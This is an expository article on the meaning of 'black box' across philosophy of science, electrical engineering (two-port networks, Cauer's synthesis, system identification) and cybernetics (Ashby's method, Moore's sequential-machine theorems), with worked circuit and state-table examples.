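# What a black box is: definitions in engineering, science and law

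## What it means to call something a black box

A black box is a system that an observer knows by its inputs and outputs, while the mechanism that turns one into the other stays hidden from that observer. A light switch and its bulb will do as an example. Someone who has never heard of electric current can flip the switch, see the bulb come on, and after a few tries know everything it takes to light the room. The circuit that closes behind the wall plate and the current that heats the filament have no place in that knowledge. Engineers, scientists, AI researchers and courts use the term for much larger systems that stand in the same relation to somebody. (The flight recorder of an aircraft, which also goes by the name "black box", is an unrelated use.)

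People can understand some things about a black box without knowing how it works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) uses a light switch and bulb to distinguish functional understanding, which covers what follows from flipping the switch, from structural understanding, which covers how and why the light comes on. Functional understanding is enough to operate the switch, but a person needs structural understanding when the bulb doesn't light, and can also apply it to other circuits.

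### Four things to settle

The statement "The lamp is a black box" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies who the observer is, where the system's boundary is, which inputs and outputs the observer can see, and what is hidden. For a lamp, these answers seem too obvious to state, but each can change even if the lamp does not.

An electrician who unscrews the wall plate and follows the cable is a different observer from the person who flips the switch. The system's boundary also matters when something goes wrong. If the system consists of the switch, the cable and the bulb, the mains supply is a further input, and a power cut is a change in that input. If the system also includes the supply, the same power cut is a fault inside the box. In either case, the person who flips the switch sees that it no longer turns on the light.

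The visible inputs and outputs depend on what an observer chooses to examine and what equipment they have. A bulb gives off heat as well as light, and someone with a meter can also measure the current it draws. Ashby observed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a radio set has one diagram of connections for an electrical investigator and another for a mechanical one. A description of a black box also needs to specify which part is hidden, because mechanisms have layers. A tenant may know how the wiring runs but not why a hot filament glows.

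With larger systems, people often leave these questions open and end up talking about different boxes. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses an example from Tomsett and colleagues of a bank's loan-risk software. The software correlates earlier applicants' income, age and address with whether they repaid on time, then estimates the risk to the bank from a new applicant's data. A teller enters the data and reads the estimate, a back-office employee uses the estimate to decide on the loan, and the applicant supplies the data and receives the decision.

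If the bank tells the applicant only yes or no, the applicant's black box is larger than the teller's, because it contains the teller's judgement as well as the software. Publishing the software would then reveal only part of what is in the applicant's box. The engineers who maintain the software work on the variables inside it. A regulator who checks the bank against anti-discrimination law has a different question, and the engineers' answers may be of little use to them.

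### Three reasons why a mechanism is hidden

Why a mechanism is hidden determines what it would take to open the box. Three reasons are common, and the word "black" does not distinguish among them.

Sometimes the person or company that has the mechanism keeps it secret. A firm that sells credit scores may withhold its formula even if it is a short sum that any customer could work out on paper if allowed to see it. Sokol and Flach, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, list proprietary systems like this as one of two main sources of opaqueness in AI, along with complexity beyond any human's grasp. They note that a proprietary system may be transparent to its creators.

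In other cases the observer can see the whole mechanism but does not understand it. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a complete record, "a mountain of computer tape", but would still have to find the water's turbulence, entropy and temperature somewhere in it. The observer needs concepts that pick out the interesting patterns. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would permission to look inside, since nobody is keeping anything secret.

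An investigator can also leave out a mechanism on purpose, which is called black-boxing. Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, built a mathematical theory that relates stimuli to responses for any kind of box, whether physical, biological or social. One of his worked examples is an amplifying box, which the theory treats without regard to its structure. Bunge called the theory superficial for this reason; he wanted to show what an approach from the outside can and cannot do. If the inside of such a box is accessible, the investigator can examine it when the question requires it.

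The reasons for calling something a black box can combine. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Black Box Method*, a short reference entry, mentions a linguist who cannot use the available knowledge of brain tissue to understand how people produce language. The linguist has access to the anatomy, but it does not help with this question, so the linguist studies speech instead.

### White, glass and grey boxes

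A white box is a system whose internal mechanism the observer can inspect. It is also called a glass box, which is arguably the better name, since painting a box white does not make it easier to see into. A grey box is a system whose mechanism the observer knows in part.

Wiener (1948) defined black and white boxes in a footnote that he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961. He first warned that the terms were "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage". His black box is an apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, but about whose structure "we do not necessarily have any information". Because of the words "not necessarily", the definition can still apply when an observer has that information but does not use it. His white box is a similar apparatus that somebody has built to a definite plan to secure a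 relation between input and output chosen in advance. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers anything an observer can inspect, regardless of who made it or why.

People can inspect a system without understanding it, which makes colour names such as "black box" confusing. In machine learning, as Zednik describes it, developers choose a system's general design, its learning procedure and the material it learns from, and training then sets its numerical parameters. The developers can typically read those parameters, but they are often the first to ask for an explanation of what the system does. The parameters interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how an input becomes an output, and the facts that would explain the output may concern patterns that do not map neatly onto individual parameters.

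These developers have a white box if the test is access, but a grey one at best if the test is understanding. Two people who apply different tests can disagree about whether the system is a black box while agreeing on every fact about it. Sokol and Flach would replace the division into black and white boxes with a continuous spectrum of understanding. That helps with the test of understanding, but it does not make clear which test a speaker has in mind.

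### Opacity and the observer

Opacity is the name for what the observer lacks: knowledge or understanding of the parts of a process that matter to the question asked. Humphreys, whose subject is computer simulation in science, gave the definition from which much of the later philosophical discussion starts. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t just in case there is, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know. ("Epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge".) With R(P) for the set of relevant elements of a process P, the definition comes to this:

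P is opaque to X at t if and only if, for some e in R(P), X does not know e at t.

Humphreys adds a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Zednik takes this impossibility to be practical, resulting from limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better techniques of analysis could make some processes no longer essentially opaque.

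Whether something is opaque can depend on the agent and the time. The lamp is opaque to the tenant but not to the electrician, and a tenant who unscrews the wall plate and learns how the circuit runs will no longer find it opaque. According to Humphreys, if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by computer, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. What counts as relevant can also vary. One mathematician may consider a step in a proof a necessary part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to include.

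"Black box" therefore describes a relation between a system and an observer, just as "out of reach" describes a relation between an object and a person. A shelf that is out of reach for a child at four can be within reach at fourteen without having moved. Zednik likewise concludes that a computing system is never opaque in itself, only to some agent.

Something can be treated as a black box without being opaque. An engineer who designed an amplifier and knows every component can still treat it as a black box by leaving the components out of a calculation. Humphreys' definition covers a mechanism that somebody withholds, but not one that is deliberately left out in this way. Wiener's looser wording does cover deliberate omission.

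### Leaving the observer out of the sentence

People nevertheless call systems black boxes without naming an observer. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, notes that philosophers, including Humphreys, talk about opacity in the same way. He suggests reading "opaque", when used like this, as shorthand for "opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability". He thinks it does not matter much that nobody has defined average ability, because simulations turn out to be opaque wherever one sets the average.

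The shorthand is harmless for simulations, where nearly everyone is in the same position. It works badly when somebody withholds a mechanism, a case Beisbart did not design it for. A scientist of average ability could follow the secret credit formula in a minute if the firm handed it over, so on this reading the formula hardly counts as opaque, although the customer can see none of it. Calling the scoring system a black box without saying for whom suggests that it is beyond human comprehension, when in fact one firm is keeping it from its customers. In such cases, writers need to name the observer.

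Beisbart also finds the phrase "relevant elements" unclear. If we divide a simulation into a few large pieces, such as one calculation for each moment of simulated time, the pieces are clearly relevant, but their results appear in the output, so a scientist can know them and the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek had proposed calling a process opaque when the agent has no access to all the steps of its justification and cannot survey them. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the process by hand. He grants that this definition removes the unclarity but finds it too narrow.

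To show why, he invents a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable exceeded 1 at one step, and what values three variables had one step earlier, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. Her knowledge also doesn't enable her to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. She has all the knowledge the earlier definitions require but still lacks understanding.

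Beisbart treats opacity as a disposition of a method. A method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He illustrates this with HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, which in one application gave an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. It is not too difficult to know why the model gave this figure, since it began in a certain state and followed certain dynamics, and the computer solved the equations to a good enough approximation. But Beisbart holds that understanding also includes being able to infer how the figure would change if the modellers treated clouds differently, which is extremely difficult.

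On this account, the lamp is not opaque to a tenant who never looked behind the wall plate, because nothing prevented the tenant from looking, though it is opaque on Humphreys' definition. Beisbart's version seems better for judging a method, because a method should not be faulted for an observer's failure to examine it. For judging a particular person's position, such as that of an applicant disputing a refused loan, the definition needs to take the observer into account. Even a printout of every computation behind the refusal would leave the applicant in roughly Susan's position, and the applicant may only want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision.

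## A sealed electrical network

Electrical engineers used the idea of a black box before they had a name for it. In the 1920s they described circuits by the voltages and currents at their terminals, without referring to what was inside. Historians disagree about where the name started, but it seems to have spread through radar work in the Second World War. A small circuit with four wires coming out of it can illustrate the idea.

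### Two pairs of terminals

Suppose a technician seals a circuit in a case and brings out four wires in two pairs. Each pair is a port if the current entering through one wire equals the current leaving through the other. A circuit with two ports is a two-port network. Examples are a telephone line, with a port at each end, and an amplifier, with one port for the microphone and another for the loudspeaker.

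An observer outside the case can measure four quantities: the voltage V1 and current I1 at port 1, and the voltage V2 and current I2 at port 2. Currents count as positive when they flow into the case by the upper wire. In a linear network, doubling the currents doubles the voltages, and the effects of separate currents add up. A linear network with no power source of its own normally obeys two equations:

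V1 = Z11 I1 + Z12 I2

V2 = Z21 I1 + Z22 I2

Each of the four Z parameters is an impedance, a voltage divided by a current, measured in ohms. According to course notes from Ankara University, an engineer can calculate or measure such parameters by opening or shorting a port. To find the Z parameters, the engineer leaves port 2 open, so that I2 is zero, and sends a known current into port 1. The first equation then reduces to V1 = Z11 I1 and the second to V2 = Z21 I1, so one experiment gives two parameters. Repeating it with the ports swapped gives the other two.

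These four parameters differ from the four quantities that the observer measures, which are the voltage and current at each port. The parameters stay the same when someone connects a different battery or loudspeaker, but the voltages and currents change. One set of readings isn't enough to work out the parameters, because it gives two equations for four unknowns. The parameters and the measurements are easy to confuse, and Meskhidze (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, writes that four numbers completely characterise a two-port but gives them as the voltage and current at each port.

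Harvey Mudd College's *Models of two-port networks* lists six descriptions, including the Z parameters. Each takes a different pair of the four variables as given and calculates the other two. If the case holds a single resistor joining the two upper wires, no current can enter port 1 while port 2 is open, so the Z parameters do not exist and the engineer has to use another description. In circuits with coils or capacitors, the parameters vary with the frequency of the current.

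### A T and a triangle

Two cases stand on a bench, each with three resistors inside. In both, the lower wire runs straight through and belongs to both ports.

The first case contains a T made of 10-ohm resistors. Two of them lie end to end between the upper terminals, and the third connects their junction to the lower wire. The first resistor carries I1, the second carries I2, and the third carries both. Adding the voltages along each path gives:

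V1 = 10 I1 + 10 (I1 + I2) = 20 I1 + 10 I2

V2 = 10 I2 + 10 (I1 + I2) = 10 I1 + 20 I2

So Z11 and Z22 are 20 ohms, and Z12 and Z21 are 10 ohms.

The second case contains a triangle of 30-ohm resistors, which engineers call a pi network because they draw it like the Greek letter π. One resistor lies across port 1, another across port 2, and the third joins the upper terminals. Leave port 2 open and send 1 ampere into port 1. The current can reach the lower wire through the resistor across port 1, which is 30 ohms, or through the other two in series, which is 60 ohms. Together the two routes have a resistance of

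(30 × 60) / (30 + 60) = 20 ohms,

so V1 is 20 volts and Z11 is 20 ohms. On the longer route the 20 volts divide equally between two equal resistors, which leaves 10 volts at port 2. Z21 is therefore 10 ohms. The triangle looks the same from either end, so Z22 is 20 ohms and Z12 is 10 ohms.

The two cases have the same four parameters, so any pair of currents produces the same pair of voltages in both, and no measurement of voltage or current at the terminals can distinguish them. This remains true when something is connected to the far end. With a 10-ohm resistor across port 2, an ohmmeter at port 1 reads 16.7 ohms for both the T and the triangle.

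This result depends on what the observer counts as an output. The same 1 ampere heats the two sets of resistors differently:

| 1 ampere into port 1, port 2 open | T of 10-ohm resistors | Triangle of 30-ohm resistors |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage at port 1 | 20 V | 20 V |
| Voltage at port 2 | 10 V | 10 V |
| Total heat | 20 W | 20 W |
| Heat in each resistor | 10 W, 10 W, 0 W | 13.3 W, 3.3 W, 3.3 W |

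The two circuits must give off the same total heat, because all the power comes in through the terminals, but the heat can be distributed differently inside each case, so an observer with a thermal camera might tell them apart without opening either. The equivalence also assumes ideal resistors. Real resistors have a little capacitance and inductance, so the two circuits would behave differently at high enough frequencies.

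An observer can still learn something about the inside from measurements at the terminals. Any network made only of resistors has Z12 equal to Z21, so an observer who measures 10 ohms for one and 50 ohms for the other knows the case contains something else, such as a transistor. The measurements rule out many circuits, but more than one circuit could still produce them.

### What the next component needs

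The technician who soldered the T knows every part of it, but an engineer connecting something to port 2 can ignore those details because the four parameters are enough for the calculation.

Suppose a 10-volt battery is permanently connected to port 1. With port 2 open, the battery drives 10/20 = 0.5 amperes into the network, and the voltage at port 2 is 10 × 0.5 = 5 volts. To find the resistance at port 2, the engineer sets V1 to zero, as if a plain wire had replaced the battery. The first equation then gives I1 = −I2/2, and substituting this into the second gives V2 = 15 I2. At port 2, the battery and the network together therefore behave like a 5-volt battery in series with a 15-ohm resistor. A 10-ohm lamp connected there will draw 5/(15 + 10) = 0.2 amperes.

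So the lamp's designer needs only two numbers, 5 volts and 15 ohms. The supplier could replace the T with the triangle and the lamp would draw the same current. The main use of black-boxing in engineering is to let people design the parts of a system separately, provided they agree on what happens where the parts meet.

The agreement must also cover the limits of each part. If all the resistors are rated for 12 watts, the T can take 1 ampere at port 1 indefinitely, but one resistor in the triangle must dissipate 13.3 watts and will overheat. The equations don't include this limit because they describe networks that stay linear and intact at any current. To find out where the equations stop applying, someone has to look inside the network or test it until it fails.

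### Cauer and the design of circuits from the outside

In these calculations the engineer begins with a circuit and works out how it behaves. Wilhelm Cauer, a German mathematician, systematically studied the reverse problem of finding a circuit that has a given behaviour. The practical need came from telephony, where engineers wanted filters that pass some frequencies and block others. At the time they mostly worked empirically, analysing one specific circuit after another.

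*Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000), whose first author is Cauer's son Emil, traces network synthesis, the branch of engineering that derives circuits from specifications, to Cauer's work. In 1924 the engineer R. M. Foster had proved which impedance functions a lossless circuit of coils and capacitors can have at a single port. Cauer built on this in his doctoral thesis of 1926. He divided the design problem into finding out which functions circuits can realise, approximating the desired behaviour by one of those functions, and finding the circuits that realise it.

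Cauer also found out how much freedom the designer has. He considered circuits with n loops made from coils, resistors and capacitors. Three matrices, L, R and D, record the inductances, the resistances and the reciprocals of the capacitances. With λ for the frequency (as a complex number), he combined them into one matrix and obtained the impedance at a port in the first loop:

A = λ²L + λR + D

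Z(λ) = det A / (λ a11)

Here det A is the determinant of A, and a11 is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting A's first row and column. For a single loop, a11 is 1 and the formula gives the familiar λL + R + D/λ.

He then left the current at the port unchanged and replaced each current inside the circuit with a linear combination of the port current and the internal currents. This turns A into TᵀAT in the formula, where T is an invertible matrix whose first row is 1 followed by zeros. Det A is multiplied by the square of the determinant of T, and so is a11, because the first row of T contributes only a factor of 1 to that determinant. The factor cancels, so Z(λ) stays the same although the matrices now describe a different circuit. If the designer may use ideal transformers, every such set of matrices corresponds to a circuit of passive parts, which supply no energy of their own.

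The T and the triangle are one example of a general fact, which is that different circuits can behave identically at their terminals. A designer can change one circuit continuously into another while keeping the impedance at the port the same. Even without transformers, Foster's method and the ladder-shaped circuits that Cauer derived from continued fractions give different wirings for the same function. This helps designers, because one of the equivalent circuits may be cheaper or easier to build, but it hinders anyone trying to find out what is in a sealed case.

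Later engineers extended the theory to networks with more terminals. A network with n ports has an n × n matrix in place of the four parameters above. McMillan (1952), in *Introduction to Formal Realizability Theory—I*, characterised the matrices that finite passive networks with any number of ports can realise.

### Where the name came from

Cauer and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Wilhelm Cauer's 1926 thesis was about finding ways to realise a "black-box". The word is theirs, so it isn't evidence that he used it in 1926.

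An even earlier date, 1921, has a similar problem. According to Meskhidze, Belevitch's summary of the history of circuit theory (1962) says the term was first used in 1921 for two-port networks, but she names no text from that year in which the phrase occurs. The date seems to come from the work of the German mathematician Franz Breisig, who in 1921 described two-ports by their voltage equations alone. His equations are good evidence that the concept existed, but they do not show that anyone called a two-port a black box, so it is safer to take 1921 as a date for the concept.

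Petrick's *Building the Black Box* supports this distinction between the idea and the word. She finds that electronic engineers described the concept before researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took it up in the 1950s and 1960s. She writes that it began as "an unnamed concept involving inputs and outputs".

Most accounts trace the name "black box" to radar. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) connects its popularity with the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. He explained in the magazine *Cabinet* (2003) that the term came from wartime radar work and meant that a user could rely on the circuit in the box to perform in a certain way without understanding the circuit.

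Radar engineers had good reason to think like this. The hollow copper parts that carried their microwaves were much harder to analyse than ordinary circuits, and the engineers constantly altered them to gain power or reduce noise. A full analysis of one part could be out of date the next day. Radio engineers had faced a milder version of the problem with loudspeakers. They replaced the loudspeaker in their calculations with a simple circuit that had the same relation between input and output, so they didn't have to calculate how the cardboard vibrated. The radar engineers wanted a similar substitute for their microwave parts. In June 1942 Wiener, who was working on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft, wrote that communication engineers specify what an instrument does between its four terminals before anyone considers what is in the box.

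The historian Philipp von Hilgers prefers to start from a sealed black case that the physicist Edward Bowen took from England to the United States in 1940, according to the summary in *Black Boxes* (Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle, 2020). The case held a prototype of the cavity magnetron, which produced the powerful short waves needed for a sharply focused radar beam. It was part of the Tizard Mission, which shared British military technology with the Americans. Borbach's *Delay* also mentions the magnetron's black box, but describes it only as inconspicuous.

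Geitz and colleagues are not persuaded, and find it more plausible that the name comes from Harold S. Black, a Bell Laboratories engineer who invented a feedback circuit for amplifying signals and described it in a 1934 paper. On this account, a "black box" was originally Black's box. They leave open whether the term first referred to a thing or a concept.

Galison's account seems the strongest of the three because it connects the phrase to a way of working that matches the phrase's later meaning. Bowen's case was black and sealed, but the mission's purpose was to give the Americans the mechanism, so its recipients were supposed to look inside. The derivation from Harold Black involves the right kind of device but depends heavily on a coincidence of names. All three accounts could be true, since engineers could have known about the case, the surname and the speckled enclosures and found the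 phrase apt for all of them.

By 1962 engineers were using "black box" as a technical term. A paper in *IRE 1962 Convention Record Part 2*, from a conference of the Institute of Radio Engineers, says that network synthesis can prescribe the internal connections of a "black box" to achieve a given function. The paper puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't explain it. By then nuclear physicists had borrowed the picture of a box with terminals, and Ashby had extended it to unknown machines of every kind.

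### Models from measurements

Network synthesis starts with a desired behaviour and produces a new circuit. Often, though, engineers need an equation that predicts the output of an existing system, such as a furnace or an aircraft. System identification is the practice of building these equations from records of inputs and outputs. Engineers call the resulting models white, grey or black according to how much physical knowledge went into them.

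A resistor and a capacitor in series are enough to show the difference. The input u is the voltage across the pair and the output y is the voltage across the capacitor. An engineer reads both every 0.1 seconds and holds the input steady between readings. If R is the resistance, C the capacitance and k the number of the reading, circuit theory gives:

y(k+1) = a y(k) + (1 − a) u(k), where a = e^(−0.1/RC)

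An engineer who knows that R is 1,000 ohms and C is 0.001 farads can calculate that RC is 1 second and a is about 0.905. The result is a white-box model because it comes entirely from known physics. The engineer needs measurements only to check it.

Another engineer knows that the case contains one resistor and one capacitor but doesn't know their values. She keeps the equation and chooses the value of a that best fits the record, which gives a grey-box model. A best fit of 0.905 again means that RC is 1 second. It doesn't determine R and C separately, because any pair with that product, such as 2,000 ohms and 0.0005 farads, would produce the same voltages. As with the T and the triangle, the ambiguity comes from what the engineer measures. Here, measuring the current too would determine both values, because a larger resistance lets less current through.

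A third engineer makes no assumption about the parts and chooses a flexible equation, such as:

y(k+1) = a1 y(k) + a2 y(k−1) + b1 u(k) + b2 u(k−1)

The engineer picks the four coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors, then tests the equation on readings not used in the fitting. The equation is a black-box model whose coefficients may predict well without corresponding to any component.

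The best kind of model depends on how good the physical knowledge is. If the capacitor leaks, its voltage under a steady input will settle below the input voltage, but the grey-box equation always settles at the input voltage, whatever the value of a. The black-box equation doesn't have this restriction, so it can fit the leak even if nobody thought of it. However, the engineer must estimate four numbers instead of one, so noise in the readings affects the estimates more, and the model is less trustworthy for inputs unlike those in the record. If the circuit doesn't leak and someone replaces the resistor with one of twice the resistance, the second engineer can double RC and predict the new behaviour at once, while the third has to measure again.

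In this field, the colour in a model's name describes how an engineer made the model. The third engineer's equation has four coefficients that anyone can read, and it would still be a black-box model even if the circuit's wiring diagram were available.

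## An unknown machine studied from outside

An engineer who fits an equation to a record of inputs and outputs has already decided what to measure and what form the equation should take. In the sixth chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, asked how someone should investigate a machine without knowing anything about it. He began with an engineer who is given a sealed box. She can apply any voltage or shock to its input terminals and observe what she can at its output terminals, and she has to deduce what she can about the contents. According to Ashby, this sometimes happened in real life, as when a secret, sealed bombsight went wrong and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

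Ashby thought the same problem arises almost everywhere. A clinician gives tests to a patient with brain damage and listens to the patient's speech, hoping to work out which mechanisms are involved. A child learns to work a door by its handle without seeing how the handle moves the latch. Ashby wrote that people constantly meet systems "whose internal mechanisms are not fully open to inspection". He included the bicycle among these systems, because a rider can see the pedals, chain and wheel but not the forces between atoms that hold the metal together.

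Ashby noted that most experimenters regard the casing as a nuisance that delays them in finding out what is inside. He proposed accepting it, at least for a while, to ask which properties of the contents an outside observer can discover and which can never be discovered from outside.

### The protocol and the table

A real system has an indefinite number of inputs and outputs, so the experimenter first has to choose some. Ashby pictured the inputs as levers and the outputs as dials, like the panel from which a ship's engineer controls the engines. The experimenter writes down the state of the levers and dials at each moment, in a record Ashby called a protocol. His first example is a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 she pushes a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. A minute later she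 accidentally pushes a button marked "!" and the box becomes 20 degrees hotter.

Once the inputs and outputs are chosen, everything anyone can learn from the box comes from rearranging this protocol. Ashby added that the experimenter needs no skill at the start, because while she knows nothing about the box, she has no reason to prefer one input to another and might as well choose by throwing dice. Skill becomes useful once she has seen other boxes of the same class.

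To show how the rearranging works, he gave a protocol of 17 entries for a box with two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter goes through the entries and notes which output followed each combination of input and output:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, three times | j, once | j, three times | f, twice |
| β | h, three times | never tried | h, twice | f, twice |

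The same combination always led to the same next output, so the box behaved like a determinate machine throughout the record. The experimenter can predict seven of the eight cases without knowing what the box is made of.

The experimenter cannot fill the empty cell by continuing to test the box, because all the observed transitions lead to f, h or j. Once the box has left g, no input brings it back for her to try β there. She can find out what β does in g only if she can reset the box or obtain an identical one.

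If the same combination leads to different outputs, the experimenter can look for a variable she has missed. Ashby's example is a chemist whose results seem erratic until he accounts for traces of chloride. Otherwise she can give up predicting single steps and look for regularities in the averages.

### Machines that behave alike

Even a complete table does not determine how the box is built. Ashby illustrated this with relays, which are electrically operated switches. Suppose a network must conduct only when relays X and Y are both energised. One contact from each relay, wired in series, will do this. Adding a second contact from X in series does not change the network's behaviour, and such additions can continue without limit. The same is true of resistors, as the T and the triangle showed.

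The machines can also differ in kind. In one of Ashby's examples, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, while the wheel dips into a trough of liquid that slows it. The input is the position of the axle and the output is the position of the wheel. In the other, a variable voltage drives a current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter records the total current that has passed. With w for the input, z for the output and primes for rates of change, both obey an equation of the form

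a z″ + b z′ + c z = w.

The values of a, b and c depend on the wheel's inertia, the friction of the liquid and the stiffness of the spring in the first machine, and on the inductance, resistance and capacitance in the circuit. If someone adjusts the parts to match, starts both machines from rest and covers everything between input and output, no series of tests will distinguish them.

Ashby called such machines isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling of their states turns the table of one into the table of the other. If an engineer's wheel is too massive to test or does not exist yet, she can therefore build the circuit instead and read the answer from the meter.

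A weaker likeness, homomorphism, allows several states of one machine to correspond to a single state of another. Ashby considered a machine with five states in which a goes to e, b stays at b, c goes to a, d goes to b and e stays at e when the table is read as follows:

| State now | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | e | b | a | b | e |

An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees only three states, K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). K always goes to M, L to K, and M to M, so this observer also sees a determinate machine, but a simpler one. Another observer can tell only whether the state is in the group a, b, c or the group d, e. She finds that the first group only sometimes leads to the second, so she would call the same machine unpredictable.

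Ashby concluded that a very large system has no single behaviour independent of the observer. In his view, science coordinates different observers' findings and is not immediately concerned with what the system "really" is.

### Memory as something an observer adds

Ashby imagines being in a friend's house when a car goes past outside and the friend's dog runs to a corner and cringes. The behaviour makes no sense to him until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months earlier. He would then naturally explain it by saying that the dog remembers the accident. But somebody who could observe everything in the dog's brain as the car went past would not need to mention the accident, because its effects would be visible in the brain.

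His second example is a calculator with a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago the operator either closed a switch, which magnetised a spot on the tape one way, or left it open, which magnetised the spot the other way. The calculator will now print 1 if the switch was closed and 2 if it was left open. Someone who can see the tape can predict the result from the tape's present state, but someone who can't has to ask what the operator did ten minutes ago, and will insist that the machine has a memory.

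An observer who cannot predict a determinate system because part of it is hidden may be able to do so by taking its past into account. From this, Ashby inferred that memory is a relation between a system and an observer. This convincingly explains when people need the word "memory". But it would go too far to conclude that nothing in the machine corresponds to memory, since a recorded tape is magnetised whether or not anyone is looking, and Ashby himself called memory in the brain "partly objective".

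One of Ashby's devices became a standard example of a machine whose response depends on a hidden state as well as the input. Cretu (2019) reports in *Learning the Ashby Box* that others have called it the prototypical black box. Judging by his journal, Ashby may have meant it to represent the environment an artificial brain would have to operate in.

### A button and a lamp

A smaller box, with one button and one lamp, shows how these ideas fit together. At each step the observer notes whether the lamp is on and whether she presses the button. Any effect of the press appears at the next step.

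| Step | Lamp | Button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | not pressed |
| 2 | off | pressed |
| 3 | on | not pressed |
| 4 | on | pressed |
| 5 | off | not pressed |
| 6 | off | pressed |
| 7 | on | pressed |
| 8 | off | not pressed |
| 9 | off | pressed |
| 10 | on | not pressed |
| 11 | on | not pressed |
| 12 | on | not pressed |

She collects the eleven transitions, following Ashby's method. The lamp changed every time she pressed the button and stayed the same every time she didn't. The obvious conclusion is that the box contains a toggle switch, a machine with two states.

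A staircase timer would have produced the same record. A press also turns its lamp on or off, but the lamp goes out by itself after three steps. The timer has four states: off, and on for the first, second or third step. During the first nine steps the observer never left the lamp on long enough to see this happen. At step 12 the lamp is on for the third step in a row, and she still can't tell which machine she has.

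At the thirteenth step, the toggle would leave the lamp on and the timer would turn it off. Suppose the lamp goes off. That rules out the toggle, but it also makes the observer's table inconsistent, because leaving the button alone with the lamp on has now led to "on" three times and "off" once. She can fix the table by adding how long the lamp has been on, which means she now treats the box as having a memory. A technician with the case open could read the timer's position without the earlier steps.

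### What Moore proved

If the lamp stays on at step 13, the observer can rule out a timer with a limit of three steps, but not one with a limit of four, which would also have left the lamp on. Even if she waits a thousand steps, a limit of two thousand remains possible.

Edward F. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved that this difficulty is general. His paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* appeared in 1956, the same year as Ashby's book. (A *Gedankenexperiment* is a thought experiment.) Moore's sequential machines have a finite number of states. The present state determines the output, and the present state and the input together determine the next state. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results, although a different experiment could tell the two apart. This is true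 even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine.

The answer changes if the observer knows an upper bound on the number of states, perhaps from the manufacturer. A timer with a limit of k steps needs k + 1 states. If the box has at most four states, a lamp that is still on at step 13 rules out every timer.

Other machines with few states may remain. For instance, the box might need a rest, so that it ignores a press made in the first step after the lamp has gone out. This takes only three states, and the observer never tried such a press. But the number of possibilities is now finite. For four states and two inputs there are eight entries in the table, each with four possible values, and the lamp may be on or off in each state. This gives

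4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576

possible machines, many of which differ only in the labels of their states. The observer can take any two that still fit the record but would behave differently from now on, and apply inputs that separate them. Each such test removes at least one possibility, so the process comes to an end.

The experimenter must also be able to move the machine from any state to any other. Moore assumed this and called such machines strongly connected. As Ashby's state g shows, if a box cannot return to a state it has left, part of its table may stay unknown however long the experiment lasts.

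If every pair of states in an n-state machine can be distinguished by some experiment, an observer needs at most n − 1 readings to distinguish any pair. To show this, one can sort the states into groups by output, then split any group whose members go to different groups under the same input, and repeat until each state is alone. Every round must produce at least one new group, because if one round changes nothing, later rounds won't either. The process starts with at least two groups and cannot produce more than n, so it takes at most n − 2 rounds. The first look at the lamp adds one reading, for a total of at most n − 1. With the four-state timer, she can tell the first lit step from the second by waiting, because the third reading is "on" in one case and "off" in the other.

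Even a complete experiment identifies a machine only by its behaviour. A rotary switch that moves one position at each press, through four positions that are alternately off and on, always behaves like a two-position toggle. Moore showed that among the strongly connected machines that share a behaviour, one has the fewest states, and it is unique apart from how its states are labelled. An observer can hope to find that machine, but the box may contain one with more states.

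Moore also found a limit that applies to someone who already has the complete table and wants to know which state the box was in when she received it. Consider a box with four states, in which the lamp is on in D and off in A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button not pressed | D | A | D | B |
| Button pressed | C | C | D | B |

The observer finds the lamp off. If she waits, states A and C both lead to D, and she can never tell which of the two the box started in. If she presses the button, A and B both lead to C, and she can no longer tell those two apart. With either test she can answer one question, but she then can't answer the other. A second box in the same starting state would solve the problem, since she could wait with one and press the button on the other.

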